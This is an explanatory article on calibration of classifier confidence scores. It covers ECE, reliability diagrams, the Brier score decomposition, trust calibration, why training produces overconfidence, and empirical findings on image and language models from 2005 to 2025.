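# Calibration of classifier confidence scores and their use in deciding when to trust AI

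## Confidence scores and what calibration means

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "toad", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most classifiers also give each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as the chance that the answer is right. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right, 60% of those it gives with confidence 0.6 are right, and so on for every confidence level.

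Calibration matters because people and machines act on the score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstruction-detection network is not confident. It also describes a medical system that passes a case to a human doctor when the diagnostic network's confidence is low. Neither arrangement works if the network gives its wrong answers high scores. When the score goes to a person, its usefulness also depends on how that person responds to it, which only experiments on people can show.

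### From an input to a confidence score

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The last layer produces one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns them into something that looks like probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

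probability of class k = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. The outputs are positive and sum to one. The classifier predicts the class with the largest output, and that output is usually the confidence score.

Suppose the logits for a photograph are 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "toad". The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 23.8, so the softmax outputs are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The answer is "cat" with confidence 0.844. Doubling every logit, to 6, 2 and 0, keeps the classes in the same order, so the answer is still "cat", but it raises the confidence to 0.980.

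The softmax formula does not guarantee that either number matches how often the network is right. Both depend on the scale of the logits, which is learned in training and can be wrong. To find out whether 0.844 or 0.980 is more accurate, we need to test the network on many labeled photographs and measure how often it is right at each confidence level.

### The definition and its origin in weather forecasting

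Guo and colleagues state the condition formally. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The left-hand side is the probability that the answer is right, given that the score is p. Out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right.

Meteorologists used the idea of calibration long before machine learning researchers did. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reported that American forecasters could produce reliable rain probabilities, using the meteorologists' word for calibrated. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defined a well-calibrated forecaster in the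 same way. For example, about 30% of the events that such a forecaster gives a 30% probability happen in the long run.

The probability in the definition is taken over a population of inputs, so a single prediction can hardly be calibrated. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, illustrates this with two predictions that both have confidence 0.7. One is right and the other is wrong, so both have nonzero errors, 0.3 and 0.7. But if seven of ten predictions with confidence 0.7 are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on those ten.

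A score can be calibrated over a whole population of inputs but badly off within groups of it, because overconfidence in one group offsets underconfidence in another. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy tracked its confidence closely over all items, but which was underconfident by 0.05 on one type of item and overconfident by 0.22 on another. The good overall figure doesn't help someone who uses such a model only for the second type.

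The definition also concerns only the class that the network chose. Lane describes two stricter versions. Class-wise calibration applies the test to each class separately, so 10% of all inputs to which the model gives a 10% probability of "toad" should be toads. Full multiclass calibration requires the entire list of probabilities to match the true frequencies at once. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) shows why someone might want more than the basic version. In its example, two models give the same top probability to "no creature" for the same picture, but they divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". A self-driving car might need to act differently in the two cases. The basic version is the relevant one for a user who only has to accept or reject the model's answer, and it is the one most researchers measure.

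### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

Softmax outputs vary continuously, so few predictions have exactly the same confidence, and researchers can't measure accuracy at a single score such as 0.844. They group similar scores instead. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width. With ten bins, for example, one bin holds all predictions with confidence above 0.8 and up to 0.9. For each bin m, they compute conf(m), the mean confidence of its predictions, and acc(m), the fraction of those predictions that are correct.

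A reliability diagram plots acc(m) against conf(m) for each bin. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The plot alone does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may involve thousands of predictions or only a few. Many papers therefore include a histogram of the scores alongside it.

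Two numbers summarise the diagram. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. The maximum calibration error is the largest single gap:

MCE = maxₘ |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Guo and colleagues recommend the maximum for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

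As an example, take a classifier that has made 1,000 predictions, and suppose for simplicity that its scores take only three values.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 440 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 112 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.052, and the maximum calibration error is 0.07. The classifier is overconfident in its two upper groups and very slightly underconfident in the lowest. ECE does not show the direction of the error because it takes absolute values, but mean confidence (0.81) is higher than accuracy (0.762), so the classifier is overconfident overall. ECE is the usual measure of calibration in machine learning, although its value depends on the choice of bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and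 colleagues, 2019) lists several other faults in it as an estimate.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model can easily get a low ECE without learning anything about its inputs. Pavlovic describes a model that is shown ten pictures, seven of them cats, and answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. Its ECE is zero because it is right 70% of the time, but it does not distinguish cats from anything else. Forecasters have long known about this problem. Bröcker (2008) points out in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that the long-run frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call a forecaster who announces that frequency every day well-calibrated "but clearly useless".

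The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination does not depend on the level of the scores. If every right answer had confidence 0.52 and every wrong answer 0.51, the scores would discriminate perfectly but be very poorly calibrated.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. For confidence scores it is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome:

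Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − aᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence of prediction i, and aᵢ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. A prediction with confidence 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted to grade forecasters in a way that did not tempt them to misreport their beliefs. With a squared penalty, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they actually believe. Brier's own version adds up the squared errors over all categories, so it runs from 0 to 2. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell one day from another and announced a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, more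 than double the penalty, even though that forecast matches the frequency of rain exactly.

Meteorologists split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, Σₘ (nₘ/n) × (conf(m) − acc(m))². It measures miscalibration, so despite the name a low value is good.
- Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy A, Σₘ (nₘ/n) × (acc(m) − A)². It measures discrimination, and a high value is good.
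- Uncertainty is A × (1 − A). In weather forecasting it reflects only how variable the weather is. When the event is "the model's answer is right", it depends on the model's accuracy, but not on the scores attached to the answers.

For the 1,000 predictions, reliability is 0.003, resolution is 0.016 and uncertainty is 0.181, which gives a Brier score of about 0.168. The classifier's overconfidence worsens the score by only 0.003, while its ability to sort its answers into better and worse groups improves the score by about five times as much.

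In the next table, the 1,000 answers are the same and only the scores change. In the second row, each score equals the accuracy of its group. In the third, every score is the overall accuracy, 0.762. The last column is for a user who has time to double-check 200 answers and picks those with the lowest confidence.

| Scores attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score | Errors among the 200 checked |
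|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 (original) | 0.052 | 0.168 | 88 |
| 0.88, 0.70, 0.56 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.165 | 88 |
| 0.762 for every answer | 0 | 0.181 | about 48 |

With the constant score, the user has to pick 200 answers to check at random and finds about 48 of the 238 errors. With the original scores, the user finds 88, even though those scores are miscalibrated. Recalibrating them would not help find more errors, because the order of the answers stays the same. It does help a user who accepts any answer with at least a 90% chance of being right. Under the original scores, that user would accept the whole top group, although only 88% of its answers are right.

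The table also shows that the Brier score measures more than calibration. The recalibrated scores are perfectly calibrated but still have a Brier score of 0.165. A classifier gets 0 only if every prediction is correct and has confidence 1. Papers often list the Brier score as a calibration measure, and *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a score of 0 as perfect calibration.

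The three-way split is exact here because the scores take only three values. With real softmax outputs, almost every prediction has its own score and forms a group of one. Lane notes that resolution and uncertainty then cancel out, so the reliability term equals the entire Brier score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, avoid this by comparing the Brier scores of the original forecasts, the same forecasts after recalibration, and a constant forecast. Miscalibration is how much recalibration would lower the Brier score, which in the example is 0.168 − 0.165 = 0.003. Discrimination is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant one, which is 0.181 − 0.165 = 0.016. These match the reliability and resolution terms above, and the method also works when every score is different.

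Poor reliability is easier to repair than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, observe that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution in the same way. With enough past cases, anyone can find that answers scored 0.95 were right 88% of the time and relabel them 0.88. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, is this type of correction. But relabelling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones when they all have the same score. DeGroot and Fienberg describe this difference with a relation they call refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if a random procedure, applied to the first one's forecasts, can reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second's. For example, it is simple to replace the three recalibrated scores with a constant 0.762, but this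 discards distinctions that cannot be recovered from the constant.

### Trust, reliance and trust calibration

A researcher can compute everything above from scores and correct labels alone, but the results don't show whether a score helps the person using it. Trust is a person's attitude towards an AI system, and reliance is acting on the system's answer. An experimenter can observe reliance directly but has to ask people about their trust. The two can differ, as when a tired doctor follows a system she distrusts, or another doctor praises a system but overrules it.

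Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust calibration means relying on the AI more when it is more likely to be right. Despite its name, trust calibration is defined here in terms of reliance, so an experimenter can test for it by watching what people do.

Calibrating a model brings its scores into line with outcomes, whereas calibrating a person's trust brings their reliance on the model into line with outcomes. Trust can be poorly calibrated even when the scores are perfect, as when a user accepts every answer regardless of its score. Conversely, a user who has worked with the example classifier for a year may have learned to treat 0.95 as "usually right, but check when a mistake would matter most", and so may rely on it sensibly although nobody has corrected its scores. With the constant score of 0.762, the model's ECE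 is zero, but users cannot calibrate their trust unless they have some other clue to which answers are weak.

Better trust calibration does not guarantee more appropriate reliance either. A user who accepts all 1,000 answers in the example handles the 762 right ones appropriately. A second user follows the scores and rejects the 200 answers in the lowest group. This user relies on the AI more where it is more often right, as trust calibration requires. But 112 of the rejected answers were right and only 88 were wrong, so the number of answers handled appropriately drops to 738. Rejecting them was still a good choice if the user can work out the correct answer unaided nine times out of ten, but not if the user then guesses. The user's own accuracy matters as much as the model's, and so does self-confidence, the user's estimate of that accuracy.

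A user who follows a calibrated score will still accept some wrong answers. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) gives the example of a model that assigns the same probabilities, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, to an easy case and a hard one. Calibration guarantees only the average accuracy across all cases with a given score, so the user cannot tell from the score which of these two answers to trust.

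## Why training can make a classifier overconfident

Most neural network classifiers learn by minimising log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. If a photograph shows a cat and the softmax output for "cat" is 0.844, the loss is −ln 0.844, or about 0.17. If it shows a toad and the output for "toad" is 0.042, the loss is about 3.17. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would be calibrated, so it is not obvious why training on it can produce overconfident models.

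### The minimum of log loss

Suppose a model cannot tell certain inputs apart, and 70% of them belong to class A and 30% to class B. If the model gives class A the probability p, its average loss on these inputs is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

This comes to 0.76 for p = 0.9, 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 0.61 for p = 0.7. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the minimum is at p = 0.7, and the same calculation puts the minimum at the true proportion in every other case. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper, and the Brier score is another example. Over a whole population of inputs, log loss is therefore lowest when the model's outputs equal the true class probabilities and so are calibrated.

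The argument assumes that the average is taken over the whole population, that the model can represent the true probabilities, and that training finds the minimum. In practice, the data are finite, the model has a fixed form, and the training algorithm stops short of the minimum or moves toward the wrong one. Miscalibration must come from the failure of one of these assumptions.

### How the logits grow

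The best-known cause of overconfidence is finite data. In a classifier with two classes, the margin m is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the other. Softmax gives a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) if the answer is right and ln(1 + eᵐ) if it is wrong.

Suppose the network now classifies every training example and 90% of new examples correctly. For simplicity, assume every example has the same margin. Further training raises that margin from 2 to 6 without changing any answer.

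| Margin | Confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong | Average test loss | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.327 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.418 | 0.082 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.002 | 0.602 | 0.098 |

The classifier gets every training example right, so the third column is also the average training loss. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the training algorithm keeps raising the margin. Meanwhile, the average test loss nearly doubles, because each extra unit of margin adds about one unit of loss to every wrong answer, while the loss on each right answer could fall by only 0.127 in total. The best margin for new examples would be ln 9, about 2.2, where the confidence is 0.9. But because the training set contains no wrong answers, raising the margin further still lowers the training loss.

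*No Free Efficiency* (2026) shows that, with more than two classes, confidence also rises with each margin between the predicted class and another class. The paper adds that growing margins do not by themselves imply worse calibration. In the example, raising the margin from 1 to 2 would increase confidence from 0.731 to 0.881, bringing it closer to the accuracy of 0.9. Overconfidence can develop when confidence rises faster than accuracy.

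Log loss also sets no upper limit on the margins. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, doubling the weights and offsets in its last layer doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) explains that log loss has no finite minimiser on such data, so the weights must grow without limit to drive the loss to zero. In practice this growth slows as the margins increase, because the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the margin is one minus the confidence, which drops from 0.119 at a margin of 2 to 0.002 at a margin of 6. The network's final overconfidence therefore depends partly on how long it trains.

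Guo and colleagues observed this pattern in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities for the test images got worse, as measured by log loss. The researchers also found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks, which can fit their training data more easily.

An experiment that changed the training process also gives some evidence that logit growth is a cause of overconfidence. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, altered the training updates. In a simplified version that he could analyse, training settles where the loss could fall further only by scaling up the confidence. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, networks trained with the altered updates on 10% of the labels were as accurate as ordinarily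 trained ones but less overconfident.

### Calibration on the training data and on new data

The table suggests looking at calibration separately on the training set and on new examples. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, do this with a simple inequality:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

The last term is the calibration generalisation gap. The inequality holds for any two numbers, so its usefulness depends on the findings about each term. Training ECE was close to zero for many kinds of network, even when the network still got many training examples wrong. The gap was no larger than the difference between test error and training error. A network with similar error rates on training data and new data should therefore be close to calibrated on the new data.

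In the main experiments, networks had to tell cars from trucks in synthetic images modelled on CIFAR-10. Some networks saw the same 10,000 images 100 times, and others received new images in each round. In the first group, a network's test ECE was below 0.05 early in training, even though its test error was still above 20%. After about 1,000 updates, it became overconfident and gave most of its answers a confidence of at least 0.9. By the end, its training error was near zero and its test ECE had risen almost to its test error. The networks that received new images had a low test ECE throughout.

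As a network's confidence approaches 1 on every prediction, its ECE approaches its test error rate. The example in the table is close to this limit, with an ECE of 0.098 and an error rate of 0.10.

Carrell and colleagues say that both findings hold in many settings but that neither is universal. Their networks used no pretraining or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). The test images came from the same source as the training images, so the results don't cover distribution shift.

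Later work has proved parts of this picture. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, define Q as the average of e⁻ᵐ over the examples, where m is now the logit of the true class minus the largest other logit. Once all training answers are right, with K classes, they show that

Q/K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1)Q.

At a margin of 6 in the two-class example, Q is 0.0025, so the training ECE can be at most 0.0025. It approaches zero as the margins grow. On new data, only an upper bound holds, and wrong answers have negative margins, which make e⁻ᵐ large. If 10% of the answers are wrong with a margin of −6, the bound is at least 40, which is useless because ECE cannot exceed 1.

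Their experiments all used small image classifiers. In one extreme case, training with Muon, a recent rule for updating a network's weights, produced very large training margins, a training ECE near zero and a high test ECE. When they changed the loss to favour margins that persist under small changes to the input, the test ECE of a Muon-trained network fell from 0.065 to 0.019. With another training method that was already well calibrated, it fell only from 0.020 to 0.017. They also saw training ECE rise and then fall during training, so "close to zero" may be too simple a description of its value partway through.

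In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) prove an inequality of the same form for smooth calibration error, which does not need bins. The error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a generalisation gap. They also derive conditions under which both accuracy and calibration are good for boosted decision trees, a related method called kernel boosting, and two-layer neural networks, which are much shallower than most networks in use.

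### Stopping before the loss is minimised

If overconfidence develops late in training, stopping earlier should help. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, prove this for logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results to get one logit, and turns the logit into a probability. They assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, that the labels come from a logistic model with some randomness, and that there are at least as many features as training examples. The model can then fit every training label, including the random part.

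Under these assumptions, training to convergence sends the test log loss to infinity and keeps the calibration error above a positive constant. Stopping at the right moment gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. This convergence is a stricter standard than a low ECE, which a constant score can also achieve. The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it in practice, because the one used in the proof depends on the unknown true weights. For many problems of this type, fitting every label also harms accuracy. The network that Guo and colleagues studied became more accurate while its log loss got worse, so the theoretical model leaves out something important about deep networks.

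Developers usually decide when to stop training by watching the loss on held-out data. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is a compromise. Log loss, like the Brier score, is the sum of a calibration error, which ideal recalibration would remove, and a refinement error, which would remain. These two errors usually reach their lowest points at different times, so when their sum is lowest, the model is still somewhat miscalibrated and could get better at separating the classes.

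The paper also analyses a linear classifier for two Gaussian classes. The classifier's error rate depends only on the direction of its weight vector, while its confidence also depends on the vector's length. It is calibrated when the length equals a measure of how closely the direction matches the best possible one, but ordinary training does not ensure this. As a penalty on large weights is weakened, either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first, depending on the data. If most features are about equally informative, calibration error usually does, which matches the paper's results for image classifiers. If a few good features are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error does.

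### Overconfidence without excess parameters

The overconfident models discussed so far are large enough to fit all their training labels. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is overconfident even when there are far more examples than parameters and the labels come from a logistic model.

The reason is estimation error. Because the sample is finite, the fitted weight vector ŵ points in a slightly different direction from the true vector w* and tends to be too long. Let θ be the angle between them. Among inputs whose fitted logit is t, the true logits have the average

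t × (length of w* / length of ŵ) × cos θ,

which is closer to zero than t. The true logits also scatter around this average. The logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1, so the scatter lowers the average true probability a little more.

Suppose w* has length 1, ŵ has length 1.2 and cos θ is 0.9. Inputs with a predicted probability of 0.9 have a fitted logit of 2.2, but their true logits average 1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. The true logits vary around this average, which lowers the actual frequency to about 0.83.

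Bai and colleagues show that logistic regression is overconfident at every predicted probability between 0.5 and 1 when the number of parameters d and the number of training examples n are both large and d/n is small. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n, so ten times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and no penalty on large weights, and they note that such a penalty generally reduces overconfidence. Logistic regression was also overconfident when they trained it on non-Gaussian data, 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 features each.

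The effect depends on the shape of the curve. A model fitted with the logistic curve is generally overconfident, but replacing that curve with a specially designed one that steepens just above zero made the fitted model underconfident. In simulations, this underconfidence appeared only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

### When minimising the loss does give calibration

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a two-class model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its scores would lower its average loss over the population. A model can meet this condition without finding the true probabilities. In the two-class example, relabelling 0.998 as 0.9 would cut the test loss from 0.602 to 0.325, so that network fails the condition badly.

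Neural networks cannot easily carry out every possible relabelling, so the main theorem considers only smooth ones, in which similar scores receive similar adjustments. For squared loss, let g be the most that such a relabelling could save and s the smooth calibration error. Then

s² ≤ g ≤ 2s.

For example, if no smooth relabelling could reduce the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for log loss.

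Whether training meets this condition depends partly on the form of the model. A deep network can carry out a smooth relabelling with a few extra layers, but logistic regression cannot, and it can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In a counterexample from the paper, each input is a single number. Class 0 is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and class 1 from −1 to 3, with equal numbers in each. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. A logistic curve cannot follow these steps. The best-fitting one is overconfident at 0.9, where it gives class 1 a probability of about 0.79 and the true probability is 0.5, and underconfident at 1.1, where it gives about 0.83 and the true probability is 1.

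Błasiok and colleagues think it plausible that training a deep network finds the relabellings that would help, because these are simple changes, but they call this conjecture informal and speculative. They also set aside the difference between training loss and test loss. That is reasonable for a model that sees a huge dataset once, since each new batch is effectively test data, but not for the image classifiers of the 2010s, which made many passes over small datasets. Berta and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, which adapts a large pretrained model to a specific task, often returns to repeated passes over limited data. A model that is well calibrated after pretraining can therefore lose its calibration during fine-tuning.

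Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the theory to language models. They sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and use the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Their theory predicts that this confidence will be calibrated if the model has only been pretrained with log loss and can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Reinforcement learning breaks the first condition because it optimises something other than log loss. Long written reasoning can break the second, since the model may not be able to predict its answer until it has worked through the problem.

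Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Models trained further to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated with either kind of answer. These results fit the prediction, but the proof is incomplete. The researchers prove that calibration is equivalent to having no helpful relabelling of this kind, but they assume that pretraining finds every easily learned improvement, and support this assumption with proofs of weaker statements.

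## How well calibrated trained classifiers have proved to be

Researchers found trained neural networks well calibrated in 2005, strongly overconfident in 2017, mostly well calibrated again in 2021 and often underconfident in 2025. Network designs, training methods and test data all changed between these studies, so the results contradict each other less than they seem to. Most of the results come from image classifiers, and language models need separate measurements.

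### Two-class problems in 2005

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems. One task was to tell the letter O from the other 25 letters, and others used medical records or data from a particle accelerator. They trained every model on 4,000 cases and used test sets of between about 4,400 and 35,000. They then drew reliability diagrams, grouping the predicted probabilities of one of the two classes into ten bins.

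The diagrams for neural networks followed the diagonal closely. Boosted trees and support vector machines, which favour a wide margin between the classes, rarely gave probabilities near 0 or 1, even when the evidence justified them. Naive Bayes, which treats each feature as independent evidence, gave too many extreme probabilities. Corrections fitted after training greatly improved the probabilities from these methods but made those from neural networks slightly worse.

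The diagrams make every method look somewhat better calibrated than it should, because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained many versions of each model and plotted the best-calibrated one for each problem. But in a separate comparison they chose the versions by their performance on 1,000 held-out cases, and neural networks were still among the three best methods before any correction. The result is well supported for small networks on two-class problems with a few thousand examples.

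### Larger networks in 2017

Guo and colleagues cited this result and reported, "with great surprise", that it no longer held. Their main comparison was between LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016. Both are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, LeNet had an ECE of 0.0485 and the ResNet had 0.1653. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while LeNet's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

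The contrast was much weaker on the ten classes of CIFAR-10:

| Network | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.033 | 0.104 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 0.045 | 0.150 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.165 |

On CIFAR-10, the DenseNet was hardly worse calibrated than LeNet. Much of the apparent decline since 2005 therefore came from the harder task, where networks make more errors and have more room to be overconfident. ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 on most of the other image and text datasets in the study. It was below 0.01 on two of them, photographs of house numbers and Reuters news articles, but the networks got only 2% to 3% of those answers wrong. Guo and colleagues point out that the ratio of ECE to error was similar to that on the other datasets.

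LeNet and the ResNet differ in many ways, so the researchers also varied one feature at a time:

- **Depth and width.** ECE grew with depth in ResNets that had 64 filters per layer, and with width in 14-layer ResNets.
- **Batch normalisation.** This technique rescales the values inside a network during training. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at both high and low learning rates.
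- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights. In a 110-layer ResNet, ECE kept falling as the penalty grew, well past the point where accuracy was best.

The weight decay result fits the explanation that overconfidence comes from growing logits, since the penalty restrains that growth. The training run in which log loss got worse while test error fell also fits it. That run used a variant of the 110-layer ResNet that drops random layers during training, and the network's final ECE was 0.127. When the researchers cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), log loss and test error both dropped sharply at first, then diverged.

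Guo and colleagues described large capacity and weak regularisation (few restraints on fitting the training data) as closely related to miscalibration, but wrote that they "cannot claim causality". Their caution is justified, because each experiment used one type of network, and a change such as batch normalisation affects several aspects of training at once. The experiments show that certain design choices of the mid-2010s were associated with overconfidence, but not that every larger or more accurate network must be overconfident.

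### Newer image models in 2021

Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested that generalisation on 180 models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), mainly using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the ImageNet networks of 2017, for which Guo and colleagues had reported ECEs of 0.055 and 0.063. One of the three, BiT, was a large ResNet. The other two did not use convolutions. The Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and processes them with an architecture designed for language, while MLP-Mixer uses only simpler layers.

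Within most families, larger models still had a somewhat higher ECE than smaller ones after temperature scaling had removed any general over- or underconfidence. For example, the larger of two ViT models had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for the smaller. But at any given accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, so size could not explain the difference between the families.

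The amount of pretraining data could not explain the differences in calibration between model families either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smallest BiT model had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. The team concluded that architecture was probably a major influence and speculated that avoiding convolutions helped. They inferred this by elimination and could not isolate the effect of architecture, because the families also differed in other parts of their training.

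The same study measured calibration under distribution shift. One set of test images had 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixelation, each at five strengths. Error and ECE generally rose with the strength of corruption, but ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for other families. Under strong corruption, the effect of size reversed, and larger models were usually better calibrated than smaller ones. The models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ordinary ImageNet also had the best combinations on newly collected photographs, on drawings and sculptures, and on photographs chosen because they had fooled an earlier network.

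Minderer and colleagues also asked which model a user should prefer if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They assumed that the user can reject low-confidence answers at a fixed cost, for example by sending those cases to a doctor. They compared two BiT models, one with an error rate 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate model had the lower total cost as long as the user rejected no more than 70% of the answers. This comparison fixes the share of rejected answers, so the level of the scores does not affect the cost. It would if the user rejected answers below a fixed confidence threshold.

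### Underconfident models

The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was an exception to the general pattern in the 2021 study. Its models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and their calibration improved when the images were corrupted. It was also the only family in the comparison trained with label smoothing.

Label smoothing changes the targets that a network learns to match. Normally the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. With smoothing of strength λ and K classes, the target for the true class becomes

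1 − λ + λ/K,

and each other class gets λ/K. For λ = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target for the true class is 0.9001. Log loss is then lowest at a confidence of about 0.9, so the network no longer gains from raising its logits without limit. But if it learns to give every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets 95% of new answers right, it is underconfident by 0.05.

Minderer and colleagues trained the same EfficientNet model with several strengths of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, a model trained with some smoothing always had the lowest ECE, and the best strength depended on how corrupted the test images were. After temperature scaling on uncorrupted images, the model trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. Smoothing had lowered confidence by an amount that happened to suit certain test sets, without making it track accuracy any better.

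By 2025, underconfidence had been found in more than one family of models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones, a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer. On ImageNet, the recent models were more accurate but had higher expected calibration error (ECE). ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. The recent models' curves lay above the diagonal in reliability diagrams, which means they were underconfident.

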